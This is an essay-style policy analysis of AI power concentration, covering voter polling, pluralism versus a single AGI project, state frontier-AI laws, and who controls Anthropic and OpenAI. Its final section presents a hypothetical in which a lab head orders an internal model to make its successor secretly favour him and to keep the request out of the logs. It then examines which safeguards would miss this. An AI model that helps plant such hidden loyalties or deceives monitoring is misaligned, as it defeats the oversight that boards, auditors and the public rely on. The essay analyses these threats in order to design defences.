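In April 2026, most American voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if that might mean giving up the lead to China, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less supportive of stricter rules than other voters, but even with that trade-off, more of them supported the rules than opposed them. The firm found something similar when it surveyed 2,299 registered voters in March 2025, though the 2025 question described a milder possible downside, that American companies would become less competitive.

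Gallup found that Americans want their country to advance in AI but also want to keep rules on safety and data security. Majorities supported independent testing by experts and cooperation with other countries on developing AI. Gallup did this research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt.

These results count against the claim that voters demand a race whatever the consequences. They are weaker evidence against the national-champion argument, because "the lead" can mean slightly better chatbots or the power to disarm a rival. RAND's players gave different advice depending on how valuable they thought it was to be first, and voters might also answer differently. A fairer test would give one random group Aschenbrenner's account of what losing would mean and another Fearon's reasons for thinking nuclear deterrence would survive, then ask both the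 same question.

AI researchers also worry about authoritarian uses of AI. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Of those who answered a question about the next 30 years, 73% thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. The question measured concern rather than probability, and AI researchers are not necessarily experts on authoritarian government.

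## Pluralism and democratic accountability

Many Americans distrust both AI companies and the government, so neither looks like a safe sole owner of the most capable AI. Pluralists would rather divide control, so that nobody has to trust any one holder completely. But a policy that disperses power in one place often concentrates it somewhere else.

### The case for spreading power

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time and the slave couldn't stop him. By this standard, people who depend on one company's AI aren't free just because the company treats them well. Voters can remove a government and customers can leave a company that has competitors, but people could do neither to a lab that had the only AI able to protect them.

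Pluralists also expect rivals to watch each other. James Madison wrote in 1788 that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", and wanted each branch of government to have the means and the motive to resist the others. In AI, a lab's competitors are among the few organisations with the skill to find a hidden loyalty in its models. They also have a reason to expose it, as Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out.

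Competition can correct mistakes too. If one lab has the wrong idea about how to make AI safe, another may try something better, and customers can switch. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, supports this with the history of Western Union, which dominated the American telegraph. In 1883, sending ten words cost 38 cents in the US and sending twenty cost 25 cents in England, so Americans paid about three times as much per word. Frazier credits Europe's greater competition, but the British Post Office had held a monopoly on inland telegrams since 1870. The example shows that a private monopoly can serve the public badly, but it supports public ownership better than it supports competition.

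The last argument is about values. People disagree about religion, family and how much risk is worth taking, and a model that hundreds of millions of people consult has to handle such questions somehow. Staff at a few companies write most of the rules for how models do this. At the G7 summit in June 2026, the unelected heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind sat on either side of President Trump, and those of Anthropic and Salesforce on either side of President Macron. *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy* (Sitaraman, 2026) treats the scene as a sign of how private wealth and power threaten constitutional democracy from within.

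### What spreading power could cost

Having more frontier labs may make the AI race more dangerous. Cotra accepts that a tighter race leaves less time to make AI safe, and Frazier concedes that having many labs may make loss of control or model theft more likely.

Whether having more labs makes a disaster more likely depends on how many of them have to fail to cause it. Suppose each lab has a 10% chance of going badly wrong, independently of the others. With three labs, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 27%, and the chance that all three do is 0.1%. Pluralism therefore reduces the risk from a plotter whom any honest lab could expose, but increases the risk if a single careless release is enough to help terrorists make a virus. Real labs aren't independent, however. A race could raise the 10% chance for all of them, and one government could put the same pressure on each. Competition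 might instead lower that chance, because companies look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to seem responsible.

Wide access raises a similar problem because it helps attackers as well as defenders. How much it helps each side varies by field. A software company can often fix a flaw within days of finding it, but no one can fix a weakness in the human immune system that quickly.

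A centralised rival might also overtake democracies that divide their chips and researchers among several labs. Current shares of computing power make this less worrying. Google alone owns several times as much AI compute as all Chinese companies combined, although it needs much of that compute for customers and other products. A project that merged the compute of the five largest American owners would have nearly three times as much as Google, but the merger wouldn't give the US any more chips.

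### Companies, countries and people inside a lab

Spreading power among companies doesn't necessarily spread it among countries or among the people inside a company. French voters would have no say over five competing American labs, even if American customers could choose among them. China's competing labs all answer to the same regulators, and rival national projects in the US and China could each help their government dominate its own citizens.

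A lab can have strong internal checks even if it has no competitors. If several people had to approve every important change to a model, a rogue executive would find it harder to corrupt the model. But those checks would do little to stop executives who colluded.

Some proposals trade one kind of pluralism for another. For example, an international AI project could give nine governments a say in frontier AI by forbidding everyone else to train frontier models.

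### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Route to concentrated power it blocks | Route it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Several labs kept level | One lab has AI that nobody else can match | Officials who keep the labs level gain power over all of them |
| One national project | A private company overpowers the government | The president and the project's managers share the only frontier AI |
| One allied project | One country's leader uses the project in secret | The project has no competitor, and its strongest member may ignore the rest |
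| Public ownership | Private owners keep all the profits or control | A government with income from AI needs its taxpayers less |
| Structural separation and non-discrimination | A cloud company starves competing labs of compute | Regulators can favour or punish particular companies |
| Selling every model used internally | Executives keep the best AI for themselves | Attackers can buy it, and the richest customers can run the most copies |
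| AI that obeys the law above its owner | A boss, general or president gives an illegal order | Whoever writes or interprets the law directs the AI |
| Open weights | A supplier charges monopoly prices or cuts users off | Small groups can remove the safeguards |
| Public deliberation over model rules | A few employees choose a model's values | Whoever frames the questions can steer the answers |

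### Several labs or one project?

*AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that having several projects could remove much of the danger of one dominant project. A government could keep labs similarly capable by blocking mergers, sending chips to labs that fall behind, or making the leader share its methods. Cotra doubts that anyone could control the gap between labs precisely. If capability doubled every month, officials would have to keep the labs within a month of each other to stop the leader from becoming more than twice as capable as its rival.

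A single Western project might reduce racing, protect its models better and gain enough of a lead over China to pause when necessary, but Forethought finds each of these benefits uncertain. China might centralise in response and try harder to steal the project's models. The project would also be hard to pause if politicians had presented it to the public as a way to beat China.

The harm to pluralism is easier to predict. Without competitors, nothing would push the project to sell good AI cheaply, and it would work more closely with the president than any one of several labs could. The government could reduce the harm by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But a monopoly would give others access only while a policy required it, and somebody could reverse that policy, whereas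 competing companies have to serve customers to survive. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would do more harm than good. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that after a fast intelligence explosion, the first project could be in a position to decide whether anyone else regained power.

Including allies might help. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US, its allies and the leading companies, similar to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. He compares it with private and national projects on seven qualities and ranks it first on five, including safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he doesn't say how much each quality should count.

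Belfield expects allies to contribute money, energy, researchers, chips and the machines that make chips. A plan for a surprise attack would be hard to hide from so many partners, which might reassure China. But he also expects the US to make the final decisions, with allies informed or consulted, and suggests putting the computing clusters in the US under American guard. An ally's main power would be to leave, but if it left after the project had trained a decisive model, it would lose its access while the US kept the weights. The Netherlands could still refuse to supply the machines for the next generation of chips, but that would take time to have an effect.

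Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes giving allies a firmer say, through a project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite network. The US would have 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone and to veto anything. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding countries. The eight other founders would have 15% of the votes between them. Without support from non-founding members, the US would need nearly all of the other founders' votes to pass a major decision, since 52% plus 15% is only just over two-thirds.

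Half of the project's data centres would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each country would also hold part of the encrypted weights. These physical powers matter more than the votes, because a country can use them even if Washington breaks the rules. Forethought acknowledges that the US might refuse the kill switches, and suggests that each country could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. The plan's author has also become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

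### Ownership and access to compute

If the government owned voting shares in a lab, it could stop a reckless executive, but a president could also use the votes to demand obedient AI. A legislature could reduce this risk by giving the votes to an independent fund whose managers the president couldn't dismiss.

Anthropic has put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Those shares won't give the public a vote on Claude, however the fund spends its money.

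Narechania and Sitaraman want rules for the whole chain of production, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications. Structural separation would stop a company from owning neighbouring parts of the chain, so a cloud company couldn't also run a lab that competed with its customers. Under a milder non-discrimination rule, the cloud company could keep its lab but would have to offer every other lab the same terms. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer such rules to antitrust lawsuits, which can take years and deal with one abuse at a time.

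Strict separation could backfire if it cut a lab off from its investors. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and rent it most of its compute. Forcing them to sell might make Anthropic more independent, but a similar rule a few years earlier could have kept it from becoming a serious competitor. A non-discrimination rule avoids that problem, though a regulator would have to decide whether two very different contracts were equally fair.

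Frazier worries more about regulation, because only large companies may be able to afford to comply. He points to medicines, where expensive trials and slow approval protect established firms. Yet he agrees with Narechania and Sitaraman that governments should provide some computing power. He cites CalCompute in California and Empire AI in New York, which are meant to give researchers and start-ups affordable access. A public cluster could be useful even if it were smaller than Google's, because independent researchers could use it to test other organisations' models.

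### Rules for the models themselves

Cotra proposes that any model a company uses internally should also be on sale to everyone. If an outside inspector could confirm that the company was selling every model it used, its executives could never have a better model than the rest of the world. The rule would need to be detailed enough to prevent evasion, because a lab could set a prohibitive price, sell a slower version, or describe months of use as testing. Even a lab that complied honestly could run a million copies of a model while its customers could afford only a hundred.

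The rule would also have prevented Anthropic from giving selected defenders a head start with Mythos. The company would have had to sell the model to attackers as well, or stop using it. A law could allow a one-month delay for safety work. If capability doubled every four months, that delay would give the lab an advantage of about 19% over its customers. If it doubled every month, the advantage would be 100%.

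Cotra's other proposal is to make companies train AI to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls so that nobody can secretly train it otherwise. This would be the most direct protection against a robot army that followed illegal orders. But in a dictatorship, AI that obeyed the law would obey the dictator, and even elsewhere the law can be unclear when someone has to act. In February 2026, federal agencies stopped using Anthropic's models on an order from Trump that a judge ruled unlawful six months later. An AI working as an official in one of those agencies would have had to guess how the judge would rule or obey the order in the meantime.

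Publishing a model's weights gives people more lasting protection against being cut off than a promise to sell it, because nobody can take back the copies. This is also dangerous, because a developer that discovers a serious problem can't recall them. Narechania and Sitaraman add that open models leave the chip and cloud markets as concentrated as before. Open weights also don't give people access to a better model that a lab keeps to itself.

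Public deliberation addresses who chooses a model's values. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes, and Anthropic trained a test model on the results. About half of the ideas overlapped with the company's own rules. The exercise showed that a lab can train a model on public opinion, but it gave the public no power because Anthropic organised the process and decided what to do with the result. A binding version would need someone to check that the company had used the public's rules, and protection for outvoted minorities.

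### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law that already applies to frontier labs. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which must cover risks from models they use only internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state, normally every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger. Frazier hopes this kind of disclosure will help customers choose safer models.

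New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. A fine that small might embarrass a lab, but it wouldn't deter someone who hoped to take over a country.

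A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same day. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits don't start until 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Until then, outsiders will mostly have to rely on what the labs report about themselves. The federal accord of September 2026 does little to change this, because it is voluntary.

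These laws came out of worries about accidents and misuse by outsiders. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers models that help with biological or other weapons, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. It doesn't mention a person who uses an obedient model to take power.

### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public describes a company that ordinary shareholders couldn't control. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders would hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A majority of the founders would control that share, so four people could decide a vote, or two if only three founders remained. If the founders couldn't agree, the share would follow the public's votes. It would disappear after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

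However, the power to choose most of the board belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust picks directors, the directors supervise the managers, and the managers and their staff decide how to train Claude.

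The trust's right to choose most of the board hasn't always guaranteed it control. In early October, it could fill four of the seven seats, but one of the four was empty, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive normally had the deciding vote in a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Amodei and his allies on the board could therefore have outvoted the trust's directors, at least until the trust filled the seat. The trust itself isn't democratic, because the public can't vote out the trustees, who elect their own successors, according to Anthropic.

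A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI's board through special Class N shares, which are unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting shares of the same name. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation would keep this control even if it sold its 26% stake. That protects the mission from investors, but it also means the people in charge could have little money at risk if the company did badly.

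State officials obtained further safeguards before they let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security issues. The foundation can also halt the release of a model. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a group that opposed the change, calls the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan but says it is still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose.

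The foundation's independence depends on who sits on its board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must not also be directors of the company. All the others may serve on both boards, so the same people can supervise themselves. The company may also face more pressure from investors soon. It added two bank chief executives to its boards in July 2026 and may list on the stock market in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

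A board's legal power may also not be enough. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the board had agreed to take him back. The staff could make the board reverse its decision because the company needed them. If AI did the research, the staff would lose this power, and so could not use it against a dangerous chief executive either.

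### A private order to an internal model

Suppose the head of a lab has a model that nobody outside the company can use. He tells it to prepare its successor's training data so that the new model will secretly put his instructions first, and to keep the request out of the company's logs. Nobody has been hurt, and he is allowed to use the model.

| Safeguard | What it might catch | What it would probably miss |
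|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | An order that a protected employee sees and reports | An order that no employee sees |
| New York's RAISE Act | A serious incident that results from the order | Everything before the incident |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Gaps in the logs or odd training data | An order just after an audit, or evidence the auditor can't inspect |
| Anthropic's trust and board | Misconduct that somebody brings to the directors | A private order, since nothing would alert them to it |
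| OpenAI's foundation | A suspicious new model, before its release | A new model that the company uses only internally |

The reporting laws fail mainly because there might be no incident to report. If the new model later deceived the company's monitoring, California might count that as a critical safety incident, but someone would first have to notice the deception, and New York's shorter reporting deadline wouldn't help until then.

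An audit has a better chance, because an auditor can look for things that the lab hasn't reported. But an auditor who only compared the lab's conduct with its published framework would have no reason to look for hidden loyalties unless the framework mentioned them. An annual audit could also come too late if AI were improving quickly.

Anthropic's directors could dismiss a chief executive they caught giving the order, even if he was a founder, since the founders' special share doesn't give them a majority of the board. The trust receives advance notice of some events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, as loops describes, but an instruction typed inside the company isn't a transfer and wouldn't trigger that notice. At OpenAI, the directors' duty to put the mission first would matter only once they knew about the order.

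An AI model might refuse to help a chief executive make his company's models loyal to him. But training it to obey the law might not be enough to make it refuse, because it isn't clear that any law forbids such a request. Forethought therefore recommends specifically requiring AI used for research to refuse to insert secret loyalties. It also wants labs to protect their systems against their senior executives and to share information about how they use their compute.

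Here, that protection would mean keeping logs that the head of the lab couldn't delete and requiring a second person to approve any change to a frontier model's training. The approval would offer little protection if he could dismiss the second person, so one of the approvals would have to come from an outside auditor. This would slow the lab down and give spies another target. It would also give the auditor a veto over the lab's work, and a government that wanted control of the lab could pressure the auditor.
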